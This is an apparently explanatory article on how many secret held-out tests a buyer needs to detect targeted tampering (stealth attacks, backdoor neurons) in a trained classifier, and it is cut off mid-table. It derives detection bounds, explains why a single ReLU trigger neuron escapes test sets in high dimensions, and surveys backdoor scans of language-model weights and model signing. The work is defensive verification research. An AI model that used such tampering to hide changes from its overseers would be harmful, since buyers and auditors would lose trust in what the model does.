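# How many held-out tests it takes to detect targeted tampering with a trained classifier

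## Classifiers, hidden changes and held-out tests

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a word such as "ship" or "frog"; other classifiers sort emails, medical scans or computer files. Engineers build most classifiers by machine learning. During training, an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels agree with those on a large set of labelled examples. Developers then usually test the classifier on examples that were not used in training. During deployment, it labels inputs that nobody has labelled before.

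Held-out tests measure how often a classifier is right, but they are much weaker at showing whether someone has altered it. A person with access to the trained classifier can change it so that one picture, or a small family of pictures, gets a label they choose, while nearly every other answer stays the same. This is targeted tampering, known in the mathematical literature as a stealth attack. For some changes, the number of test inputs needed to detect the tampering can grow exponentially with the dimension of the space in which the classifier represents its inputs.

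Suppose a company buys an image classifier, which the supplier sends as a file. The company holds 10,000 labelled test pictures that its own staff took and have shown to no one. The classifier resembles one that Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) trained in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so the classifier's input is a list of 3,072 numbers. The company's pictures are separate from CIFAR-10's own 10,000 test pictures, which anyone can download.

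If each colour value can take 256 levels, the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits, so the buyer will only ever test a tiny fraction of them. This alone is not a problem, because most of those pictures are noise that no camera will ever produce. Detection depends on how likely the change is to affect a picture of the kind the buyer tests.

### Inside the network

An image classifier of this type is a neural network. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, describe it as a map from pixel values to a list of scores, one per class. The predicted class is the one with the largest score. The network computes the scores in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant, called a bias, to each sum and applies a simple function to the results. Training sets the weights and biases.

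The network can be divided into two parts. The first part turns the picture into a shorter list of numbers, the feature vector, and the second part turns the feature vector into a decision. In the CIFAR-10 network, the first part reduces 3,072 pixel values to 128 features, and the last four layers form the second part. The space of all such vectors is the feature space, and its dimension n is the length of the vectors, here 128. Because the second part receives only the feature vector, two pictures with the same feature vector must get the same label, however different they look. A change to the second part therefore alters decisions in regions of feature space, and it affects a picture only if the picture's feature vector lies in one of those regions.

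The smallest unit in a layer is a neuron, and the most useful kind for this subject is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, subtracts a threshold to get s, and outputs max(s, 0), which is s if s is positive and zero otherwise. For example, a neuron with weights 1, 2 and −1 and a threshold of 1.5 outputs 0.4 for the features (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), because their weighted sum is 1.9. It outputs exactly zero for the features (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), because their weighted sum is 0.7, which is below the threshold.

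The threshold of a ReLU neuron defines a flat boundary in feature space. The neuron's output is positive on one side and zero on the other, so on the zero side it contributes nothing to later layers. If a network contains an extra ReLU neuron and the feature vectors of all the test images lie on its zero side, the network's scores on those images are exactly what they would be without the neuron. Tyukin and colleagues observed this in a network that classifies handwritten digits, where the added neuron's output was zero on all 2,475 held-out test images.

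Test sets can also fail to detect the removal of neurons that were there from the start. The same researchers removed neurons one at a time from a layer of 128 in the CIFAR-10 network and compared the network's answers on 1,000 pictures. For 85 of the 128 neurons, removal changed none of the answers.

### The two conditions of targeted tampering

The buyer's 10,000 pictures are a held-out set, which means they are test inputs that were not used in training and are unknown to whoever may have changed the model. It is also called a validation or verification set in papers.

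The test inputs need to be secret because no published test set, however large, can rule out targeted tampering. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban (2020) point out in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that someone who has the test inputs and can alter a large part of the network can retrain it to give the old answers on all of them and a new answer on one more input. This is easiest when the altered part has more adjustable parameters than there are inputs to match. They therefore study a tamperer who knows an upper limit on the size of the held-out set but nothing about its contents.

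Their formal statement has two conditions. Let F be the original model and G the changed one, each returning a score for the class in question. Let x′ be the trigger, an input that the tamperer knows and the owner does not. The tampering succeeds if

- |F(x) − G(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the held-out set, and
- |F(x′) − G(x′)| ≥ Δ for the trigger x′.

ε is a small tolerance and Δ is a large change, in practice large enough to give the trigger a different label. The 2020 paper required the second change to be exactly Δ, which the 2021 paper relaxed to at least Δ. With a ReLU neuron, ε can be zero, for the reason just given. The definition includes a tolerance because other neurons, such as the sigmoid, whose output approaches zero without reaching it, change the classifier's output slightly on every input.

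Neither condition depends on the correct label. The original model may have been wrong about x′, and the tampering may even correct it. Because the definition concerns change, testing for it requires a reference model, which is the original, untampered model or, if that is unavailable, a record of its outputs. The buyer has such a record if, for example, its staff ran the 10,000 pictures through the developer's own copy during a trial and kept the answers.

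A change to a network almost never affects only the single trigger named in the definition. The trigger region is the set of all inputs on which the tampered model and the original give different outputs, and the trigger probability, p, is the chance that one input drawn from the test distribution falls inside it. The region's size depends on which outputs the tester records. If the original scores a picture 7.1 for "truck" and 6.8 for "car", and the tampered model raises "car" to 6.9, the scores differ but the label is still "truck". The trigger region is therefore larger for a buyer who keeps the full scores than for one who keeps only labels.

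*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) instead defines triggers by what the tamperer intended. It starts from a yes-or-no function that marks certain inputs as triggers, then allows two kinds of error: marked inputs on which the hidden behaviour fails to appear, and unmarked inputs on which it appears anyway. The second kind helps a tester, because those unmarked inputs also belong to the trigger region, and a held-out picture that hits one of them exposes the change just as well as an intended trigger would.

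### Adversarial examples and data poisoning

Two better-known threats resemble targeted tampering and call for different tests.

An adversarial example is an input altered so that an unmodified classifier changes its answer, often by a perturbation too slight for a person to notice. Bastounis and colleagues show a picture of a peacock that a network labels correctly at first but labels "scorpion" after such a perturbation. They report that the weakness appears in all convolutional networks (the standard design for images) and for almost any picture. Comparing the classifier with the reference model doesn't reveal the error, because the reference model makes the same mistake.

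A trigger does not have to fool the original network. Tyukin and colleagues showed 20 trigger images to untouched digit-reading networks, which labelled 14 of the images as the digit the researchers had built them from, and only the tampered network gave the tamperer's answer.

In data poisoning, the adversary inserts or modifies training examples, and ordinary training then builds the flaw into the model. This makes the tester's job harder because no clean version of the model ever existed. Retraining on clean data would produce a different network that also disagrees with the poisoned one on many inputs the attack didn't target. The usual standard of stealth is also looser, since a poisoning attack counts as successful if accuracy on held-out data stays within the margin the user expects. Someone who tampers with a trained model can aim for no change at all on held-out data, without retraining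 the model.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, includes a third category, model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model's parameters directly. Targeted tampering fits best there, although the taxonomy lists model poisoning as a training-stage attack and the tampering here happens after training.

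### Who could change a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that the team that trains a large model is generally not the team that uses it. Several parties may have handled the model file before it reaches the buyer.

In 2020, Tyukin, Higham and Gorban had in mind an attack by an insider, a disgruntled or corrupt member of a large development team. Their later paper adds IT staff where the system runs. An insider at the developer can tamper with the classifier before anyone makes an official copy, which then contains the change.

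A redistributor passes on a model that someone else made, often through a public repository. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest such site, and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, attackers hid a Windows remote-access program at the end of language-model files. They later altered the template that wraps each user's prompt, so that the model would print the command for unpacking the program. None of this was targeted tampering with weights, and five models in three million is few. But it shows that attackers distribute malicious models through public repositories and that users download them.

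An outsourced trainer runs the training for the customer and so controls the code, the computers and the finished parameters. The customer may have no other copy of the parameters to compare them with.

A host runs the model on its own machines and sends back only answers. A third party may tamper with the model there. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports a warning from the security firm Eclypsium that intruders could alter a model's behaviour through the firmware and software of the computers that run it. The host may also have its own motive to change the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines providers that advertise one language model and quietly run a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines the harder case in which the provider makes this switch for only a fraction of requests, which saves money and leaves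 most responses genuine.

That last practice, the substitution in *API-TAIL*, affects requests at random, so a customer who repeats any question often enough may get a wrong answer. Targeted tampering affects a fixed trigger region, so the buyer learns nothing new about that region by running the same 10,000 pictures a second time.

### Integrity checks and cleanliness checks

A buyer may want an integrity check, which tests whether the model is the one the developer released, or a cleanliness check, which tests whether it contains hidden harmful behaviour.

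Model signing lets a buyer check that a model's files have not changed since they were signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard that NVIDIA uses to sign the models it hosts in its catalogue. The signature covers a list of the model's files, each with its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The buyer recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. This works regardless of the size of the trigger region or the dimension of the feature space. But Google (2023), which helped to develop model signing, conceded that it "cannot answer every question" about a model, and a file that an insider altered before the signing will pass.

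*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a cleanliness check that computes a score from a language model's weights and raises an alarm if the score exceeds the highest score among a set of clean models. The result depends on which clean models are used to set that threshold. When tested on six clean models that had gone through different training recipes, the scan wrongly flagged two. After the weight changes were rescaled to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 tampered models in that run. For one model family, Qwen, the threshold was based on a single clean model. A hash comparison doesn't depend on a set of clean models, but it doesn't help a buyer who distrusts the developer.

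A buyer can check a model's answers on held-out pictures against the original model's recorded answers or against the true labels, and the first check is much stronger. If the buyer has the recorded answers and ran both models under the same numerical settings, one mismatch among the 10,000 pictures proves the model was changed. If the buyer has only the true labels, one extra mistake is almost no evidence of tampering, because the untampered CIFAR-10 network was right on 87.56% of its test pictures and so got about 1,244 of 10,000 wrong. Even with a perfect record of the original's answers, the buyer can detect the change only if at least one test picture falls in the trigger region.

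## How many random tests reveal a change of a given size

If the trigger probability is p, one test picture misses the trigger region with probability 1 − p. If the buyer draws the pictures independently of one another, these chances multiply, and all m pictures miss with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The buyer wants that to be at most η, the miss probability they can accept. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ᵐ ≤ η gives

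m ≥ ln(1/η) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/η) / p.

The approximation works because −ln(1 − p) ≈ p when p is small. At η = 0.05, ln(1/η) ≈ 3, so the buyer needs about 3/p tests.

| Trigger probability p | Tests for a 5% chance of a miss | Tests for a 1% chance of a miss | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 0.005% |
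| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 99% |

Cutting the accepted chance of a miss from 5% to 1% takes only about 50% more tests. But if a random test is one-tenth as likely to land in the trigger region, detecting the change takes ten times as many tests.

The buyer can stop at the first mismatch between the model's answer and the reference model's. On a tampered model, the first mismatch comes after 1/p tests on average, but the number varies a lot, and a buyer who gave up after 1/p tests would miss the change about 37% of the time. An untampered model produces no mismatches, so the buyer has to run all the planned tests to clear it.

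### What 10,000 clean tests rule out

The buyer rarely knows p in advance, but can calculate an upper bound on it when m tests show no mismatch. Setting (1 − p)ᵐ to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event never happens in m independent trials, its probability is below 3/m with 95% confidence. For 10,000 pictures without a mismatch, the bound is 0.0003.

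Here p is the probability that a single random test reveals the change. The 95% confidence level means that if p were 0.0003 or more, 10,000 tests would all miss the change at most 5% of the time. If p were 0.0002, they would all miss it 14% of the time, and if p were 0.00001, 90% of the time.

These tests need no labels, since the buyer only checks whether two models agree. A buyer with a working copy of the reference model can run any picture through both, so running 3 million tests requires computing time and collecting enough pictures. If the buyer has only the reference model's recorded answers, they can test only the pictures in that record.

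### The cost of having only labels

Now suppose the buyer has correct labels but no reference model. The buyer knows that the developer's original classifier is 95% accurate. The tampering turns right answers into wrong ones on one picture in a thousand, which lowers accuracy to 94.9%. A single mistake is almost no evidence of tampering, because the original classifier also makes mistakes, so the buyer has to count mistakes and test whether more than 5% of answers are wrong.

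Let e be the original's error rate. In m tests the tampering adds about m·p mistakes. The ordinary count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(m·e(1 − e)). The extra mistakes grow in proportion to m and the chance variation only in proportion to √m, so the difference stands out eventually. For 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the buyer needs a threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the count expected from the original and 1.645 below the count expected from the tampered model. The two expected counts must therefore lie about 3.29 standard deviations apart:

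m·p ≈ 3.29 × √(m·e(1 − e)), which gives m ≈ 10.8 × e(1 − e) / p².

With e = 0.05 and p = 0.001, this comes to 514,000 pictures, or 519,000 after allowing for the tampered model's slightly larger variation. Out of 519,000 labelled pictures, the original model would get about 25,950 wrong, with a standard deviation of 157, and the tampered model would get about 26,470 wrong. The buyer flags the model as tampered with if it gets more than roughly 26,210 wrong. Comparing the model with the reference model detects the same change using 2,995 unlabelled pictures.

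If a change affects a fraction p of pictures, the number of comparisons the buyer needs grows as 1/p, while the number of labelled pictures grows as 1/p², so the gap between them widens as the change shrinks. For a change that affects one picture in a million, the buyer needs 3 million comparisons or about 500 billion labelled pictures.

Even these figures overstate how well the labels-only test works, because they hold only if the buyer knows the original's accuracy exactly and every changed answer goes from right to wrong. An accuracy of 95% that the developer measured on 10,000 pictures has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, more than twice the drop the buyer is looking for. Some changes may also correct the original's mistakes, and a tampered model that gains as many right answers as it loses will pass an accuracy test no matter how many pictures it uses.

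A better test statistic would not remove the difference between the roughly 1/p tests needed with a reference model and the roughly 1/p² needed with labels alone. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, start from the known result that, when both kinds of error matter equally, the number of samples needed to tell two distributions apart is within a constant factor of 1 over their Hellinger divergence. For a test that returns "yes" with probability a under one hypothesis and b under the other, this divergence is 1 − √(ab) − √((1 − a)(1 − b)). With a reference model, the mismatch rate is 0 for an untampered model and p for a tampered one, so the divergence is about p/2. With labels alone, the error rates are e and e + p, so the divergence is about p²/(8e(1 − e)). The difference therefore comes from the original model's ordinary errors, and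 if it made none, labels would work as well as a reference model.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two language models' scores question by question, because much of the chance variation comes from which questions are in the set. For a deterministic classifier, comparing answers picture by picture removes this variation entirely. The total number of errors can also reveal a change if both totals come from the same pictures. If the original got 1,244 of these 10,000 wrong and the delivered copy gets 1,245 wrong under the same numerical settings, the model has changed.

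### What breaks the law

The formula (1 − p)ᵐ rests on assumptions that real test sets often violate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, list the equivalent conditions for ordinary software: the output depends only on the current input, the tests are independent, the chance of failure stays constant, the tester notices every failure, and the inputs in later use have exactly the same distribution as those in the operating record. They insist on "exactly" and give an example that resembles a trigger. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, switched on by a particular combination of inputs, in which it stops performing its normal function. The supplier's operating record will normally not contain that combination. A customer whose inputs include it, but otherwise match the record, will see failures that the statistics did not predict.

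The most common problem is that test inputs depend on one another. Suppose the buyer's 10,000 pictures are really 1,000 scenes, each photographed ten times from almost the same spot. If the ten shots of a scene always fall inside or outside the trigger region together, the buyer has in effect run 1,000 tests, and the bound on p is 0.003 instead of 0.0003. Language-model evaluations have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, reports that standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times the usual ones. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent tests, a factor of three means that the evaluator has about a ninth as many of them as it seems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases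 of a question as a single unit when estimating error, and the buyer could do the same with all shots of a scene.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, modelled an assessor who is unsure whether a program's runs are independent. In some scenarios assuming independence did no harm, but in others a record with no failures gave less confidence than a record with a few, because strongly correlated runs would also produce an unbroken string of successes. In a companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they warn that in the worst case even slight correlations between failures can make a reliability claim dangerously optimistic. The buyer of an image classifier can remove dependence by drawing the test pictures at random from a large pool, because the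 classifier's output for one picture doesn't depend on earlier pictures, so dependence can enter only through the choice of pictures.

A system that keeps retaking a test will eventually pass, however bad it is, as Littlewood and Wright (1997) point out in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. They discuss the shutdown software of a nuclear reactor, which had to show a failure rate below one in a thousand demands. At 99% confidence, that takes 4,603 demands without a failure, as in the table above. A model with p = 0.001 passes 4,603 tests 1% of the time, so a supplier who submits twenty such models, each tested on fresh pictures, has an 18% chance of getting at least one accepted. Reusing the same pictures is worse, because each rejection gives the supplier some information about what the set contains.

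If the whole held-out set leaks, the law no longer applies. The multiplication at the start of this section assumes that the trigger region is fixed and the pictures are drawn at random, independently of it. A tamperer who has the pictures can arrange the region to avoid them all, as Tyukin and colleagues noted, and then the chance of a miss is 1 whatever m is. After a partial leak, only the pictures that stayed secret count towards m. One safeguard is to collect the pictures after the model has arrived and the buyer has recorded its hash, so that the trigger region is fixed before the pictures exist. This requires a working reference model, because no old record will cover new pictures.

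Finally, outputs may vary from run to run. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and *evalci* notes that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A classifier's outputs may also vary if different hardware rounds numbers differently, changing the label of a borderline picture. Suppose an untampered copy disagrees with the reference on 1% of pictures for such reasons, and tampering raises this to 1.1%. One mismatch then no longer proves tampering, so the buyer has to compare mismatch rates, which takes about 112,000 comparisons instead of 2,995.

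It helps to measure the background first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. But if the buyer believes the background is 1% when it is really 1.1%, an untampered model will look tampered, and running more tests will make the false alarm more likely. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for data in which an adversary has corrupted a small fraction: for some pairs of distributions, a test designed for slightly too little corruption fails completely as the sample grows. The paper also shows that corruption well below the Hellinger divergence does no damage. In the comparison with a reference model, this corresponds to background noise well below p.

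Reruns can often make the shorter test usable. Mismatches caused by random noise mostly disappear when the buyer runs the same picture again, while a trigger gives the tamperer's answer every time. So the buyer reruns only the pictures that disagreed, several times on both models, and keeps those where the disagreement persists. Borderline pictures will still cause some trouble. If the buyer can't rerun anything, they can count every mismatch as possible tampering and accept a longer test. By Littlewood and Wright's figures, showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes 4,602 tests with no failures, 6,635 with one and 18,778 with nine.

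### The precedent in safety-critical software

Engineers who certify aircraft and reactor software faced this limit long before anyone studied tampering with classifiers. Butler and Finelli applied the same formula to programs such as flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). The typical requirement was a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would still be 114 years. For a controller that reads its sensors ten times a second, the requirement is equivalent to 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input.

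Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two ways around the problem. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 0.98 per input to below 0.001 over the first six recorded stages of debugging. The trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. The other was to have several teams write the program separately and let the versions vote. If three versions each failed independently once in a million runs, at least two would fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the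 original problem required.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian methods. A Bayesian tester starts with a prior, a probability distribution expressing their beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini first used a prior meant to express ignorance. After t₀ hours without failure, a tester with this prior gives a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) to a further t hours without failure, which is one half when t equals t₀. Similarly, a buyer who starts by treating all values of p as equally likely, and then tests 10,000 pictures without a mismatch, should expect even odds of at least one mismatch in the next 10,000. Littlewood and Wright found that using Bayesian methods with this uniform prior only reduces the number of clean demands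 the reactor software needs from 4,603 to 4,602.

A stronger prior shortens the test, but only by assuming most of the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the software has a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In one of their examples, the tester had to believe before the test that this chance was already 46%, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

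The ignorance prior is also wrong for a tampered classifier. It makes p = 0.5 as plausible as p = 0.00001, but nobody trying to hide a change would choose p = 0.5. A more realistic prior puts some probability on the model being genuine and the rest on a change of a particular size. Each clean test then multiplies the odds of tampering by 1 − p. A buyer who starts with a 1% chance of a change with p = 0.001 can reduce it to about 1 in 2,000 with 2,995 clean tests. If the change they fear has p = 0.000001, 10,000 clean tests multiply the odds by only 0.99. Reassurance about changes that small has to come from other evidence, such as a signature on the file.

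Cheaper computing has moved the limit on what testing can show since 1993. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers could now simulate far more tests, so more of the remaining doubt concerned the test equipment and the means of judging the answers. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. What a tester can show depends on how many tests they can run, which is encouraging for image classifiers because they are much quicker to test than an aircraft.

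The buyer is worse off than the aviation engineer in another respect. A software fault that is rarely triggered rarely does harm. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each showed up only once in 5,000 years of running, and most users could tolerate those. But a tamperer who can submit the trigger doesn't have to wait for it to occur by chance, so making p smaller makes the change harder to detect without making it less useful to them.

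These formulas do not depend on the dimension of the feature space. A classifier with two features and one with 128 both need 2,995 tests if p is 0.001, and 10,000 clean results give the same bound of 0.0003. A higher dimension can raise the number of tests needed only by making p smaller.

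## Why the number can grow exponentially with dimension

Dimension affects the trigger probability because it determines how quickly volume shrinks with radius. Halving the radius of a disc leaves a quarter of its area, and halving the radius of a ball leaves an eighth of its volume. In n dimensions, halving the radius leaves (1/2)ⁿ of the volume, which is about 3 parts in 10³⁹ for the 128 features of the CIFAR-10 network. A region can therefore be half as wide as the feature space and contain almost none of its volume. Tyukin and colleagues used this fact in their 2020 paper to prove that a one-neuron change will probably go undetected by any held-out set that is not exponentially large in n.

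### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about feature vectors rather than pictures. Let x′ be the trigger's feature vector and y the feature vector of a test picture. There are four premises:

- Every feature vector lies in the unit ball of dimension n, which means that its length is at most 1.
- The held-out set is any m points in that ball.
- The tamperer draws x′ uniformly at random from the ball, so that regions of equal volume are equally likely to contain it.
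- The change consists of one neuron that acts only on feature vectors well aligned with x′.

The inner product ⟨x′, y⟩ multiplies two vectors feature by feature and adds up the results, which is the weighted sum that a neuron with weights x′ computes on input y. The alignment of y with the trigger x′ is the ratio ⟨x′, y⟩ / ⟨x′, x′⟩, so the trigger's alignment with itself is 1. For example, with two features and a trigger at (0.6, 0.5), ⟨x′, x′⟩ is 0.61. A test picture at (0.9, 0.3) has an inner product of 0.69 with the trigger and an alignment of 1.13, and one at (0.2, 0.8) has an inner product of 0.52 and an alignment of 0.85.

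The selectivity γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the alignment below which a test picture cannot reveal the change. At γ = 0.9, the picture at (0.9, 0.3) reveals it and the one at (0.2, 0.8) does not. Tyukin and colleagues put the neuron's threshold halfway between γ and 1, so at γ = 0.9 a ReLU neuron becomes active at an alignment of 0.95. This margin gives smoother neurons, such as the sigmoid, enough room for their output to fall from large on the trigger to negligible on the tests.

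Under these premises, the change escapes all m tests with probability at least

1 − m(1/(2γ))ⁿ.

### The proof

Take one test picture y and ask which triggers it could reveal. They are the vectors x′ with ⟨x′, y⟩ ≥ γ⟨x′, x′⟩. Writing |x′|² for ⟨x′, x′⟩, the squared length, and dividing by γ gives

|x′|² − ⟨x′, y⟩/γ ≤ 0.

Adding |y|²/(4γ²) to both sides completes the square:

|x′ − y/(2γ)|² ≤ (|y|/(2γ))².

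This describes a ball centred at y/(2γ) with radius |y|/(2γ). Since |y| is at most 1, the radius is at most 1/(2γ).

Volume in n dimensions grows as the nth power of the radius, so this ball has at most (1/(2γ))ⁿ times the volume of the unit ball. Any part of it outside the unit ball contains no triggers, so a uniformly drawn trigger lands in it with probability at most (1/(2γ))ⁿ.

Each of the m tests has its own ball, so the chance that the trigger lands in at least one ball is at most the sum of the separate chances, m(1/(2γ))ⁿ. If it lands in none, every test picture has an alignment below γ, so a ReLU neuron leaves the model's scores on all the tests unchanged, which proves the theorem.

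The geometric part of this proof comes from *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018), which describes how to repair single errors in a working AI system without retraining it. The method adds a simple classifier that recognises the faulty situation and leaves every other situation alone. Like a hidden change that must not affect test answers, a repair that must not affect correct answers needs one point that a flat boundary can separate from many others. Such points are easy to find in high dimensions.

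### What the bound amounts to

At γ = 0.9, the bound is 1 − m/1.8ⁿ. It stays above zero as long as m is below 1.8ⁿ.

| Dimension n | Tests at which the bound reaches zero, γ = 0.9 | The same with γ close to 1 | Chance that the change escapes 10,000 tests, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 357 | 1,024 | no guarantee |
| 20 | about 127,000 | about 1 million | at least 92% |
| 50 | about 5.8 trillion | about 1,100 trillion | at least 99.9999998% |
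| 128 | about 5 × 10³² | about 3 × 10³⁸ | practically certain |

The bound can be positive but weak. With 357 tests in 10 dimensions, the theorem guarantees the tamperer only about a 0.01% chance of escape. The guarantee reaches 95% only when the held-out set is at most one-twentieth of the size at which the bound reaches zero. That limit is 17 tests in 10 dimensions and about 290 billion in 50. A buyer who wants a miss probability of at most η needs at least (1 − η)(2γ)ⁿ tests. For η = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, that is 340 tests in 10 dimensions, 121,000 in 20 and 5.5 trillion in 50.

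Tyukin and colleagues summarize their result as 2ⁿ, which is the limit of (2γ)ⁿ as γ approaches 1. This limit makes tampering look somewhat harder to detect than it is when γ is smaller. In 50 dimensions, 2ⁿ is 194 times as large as 1.8ⁿ, the value at γ = 0.9, because a 10% difference in the base compounds 50 times.

When γ is 1/2 or less, the bound is useless. The ball of triggers that one test could reveal then has a radius of at least 1, so its volume is at least that of the unit ball, and 1 − m(1/(2γ))ⁿ is zero or negative even for a single test. This is a weakness of the proof, and hidden changes with γ this low may still be hard to find. For example, a ReLU neuron with γ = 0.5 does not act until the alignment reaches 0.75. Replacing γ with 0.75 in the proof gives a bound of 1 − m/1.5ⁿ, which in 50 dimensions stays positive up to about 638 million tests.

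The number of tests needed still grows exponentially with dimension even if the change does start to act at an alignment of 0.5. The ball of triggers that a test could reveal is then as large as the unit ball, but its centre lies on the unit ball's surface, so the two overlap only in a lens. This lens fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, so in n dimensions it fills at most 0.87ⁿ of the unit ball's volume. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, found the same rate when both the trigger and the test picture are random. By their formula, a random test in 200 dimensions has about a 1 in 41 trillion chance of revealing a random trigger of this kind.

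### Random tests and random triggers

The formula (1 − p)ᵐ assumes that the trigger region is fixed and the buyer draws the pictures at random, whereas the 2020 theorem assumes that the pictures are fixed and the tamperer draws the trigger at random.

Unlike the formula, the theorem requires only that the pictures' feature vectors lie in the ball. Gorban and colleagues point out that their result holds for any finite set of points, wherever they came from. The bound is the same whether the buyer photographs each scene ten times, hires an expert to pick unusual pictures or spreads the feature vectors as evenly as possible, provided that the choice of pictures does not depend on the trigger.

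Choosing each picture based on earlier answers does not help either. Until a test reveals the change, every answer matches the reference model's, so the buyer could have predicted it. The pictures the buyer would test up to that point therefore form a fixed list, to which the theorem applies. Picking the list at random does not help, because the bound holds for every list and therefore for the average over lists.

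A buyer who tests on random pictures thus has a known chance of detecting any trigger region of a given probability, wherever the tamperer placed it. The tamperer can also choose the trigger at random, and then has a known chance of escaping any held-out set, however the buyer chose it. The tamperer's chance is over the random choice of trigger. In a model that the buyer already holds, the trigger is fixed, so a given set of 10,000 pictures either reveals it or does not.

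The sum in the proof also treats the m balls as if none of them overlapped, which is the best possible placement for the buyer. Some balls overlap when tests are chosen at random, so a 5% miss probability takes about 3/p random tests, while the theorem's minimum is only 0.95 times (2γ)ⁿ.

The placement of a single test matters little on average. Grechuk and colleagues calculated the chance that a test picture reveals a trigger when both are drawn uniformly from the ball. For a change that acts at alignments above γ, with γ greater than about 0.707, this chance is at most ½(1/(2γ))ⁿ and approaches that value as the dimension n grows. The theorem's upper bound for a perfectly placed test is only twice as large.

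A short trigger is much easier to reveal than a long one, however, because a test picture's alignment is its inner product with the trigger divided by the trigger's squared length. At γ = 0.9, most of the average chance comes from triggers about 0.79 times as long as the test vector. In 50 dimensions, only about 8 in a million uniformly drawn vectors are shorter than 0.79, and 99.5% are longer than 0.9. The typical trigger is therefore near the surface of the ball and far harder to find than the theorem's minimum suggests.

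### Whether exponentially many tests are enough

The theorem shows that exponentially many tests are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. To see whether they are, suppose that for any feature vector in the ball, the buyer can find a picture that produces it. The buyer can then place tests anywhere in the ball, and the problem becomes one of covering a sphere with caps.

A ReLU neuron with γ = 0.9 acts at alignments above 0.95. The hardest triggers to reveal are those of length 1. A test vector of length 1 reveals such a trigger if the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.95, so the angle must be less than about 18 degrees. Each test therefore reveals every length-1 trigger within a circular cap around it on the surface of the ball. A shorter trigger of length r only needs a cosine above 0.95r, so the same test reveals it from a wider angle. If the caps cover the whole sphere,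 the tests reveal every trigger in the ball except the zero vector, for which the neuron would have no weights.

Let Ω be the fraction of the sphere's surface that one cap takes up. Any covering needs at least 1/Ω caps. Caps overlap, and a theorem of Böröczky and Wintsche limits how much overlap a good covering needs. Naszódi (2014) gives a short proof in *On some covering problems in geometry*, using a result about greedy selection, in which each new set is the one that covers the most uncovered points. With d = n − 1, there is a covering that uses at most (d ln d + d ln ln d + 5d)/Ω caps.

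| Dimension n | The theorem's figure, 1.8ⁿ | Fewest tests that could reveal every trigger, 1/Ω | Tests that suffice if well placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 357 | 263,000 | 19 million |
| 20 | 127,000 | 43 billion | 7.3 trillion |
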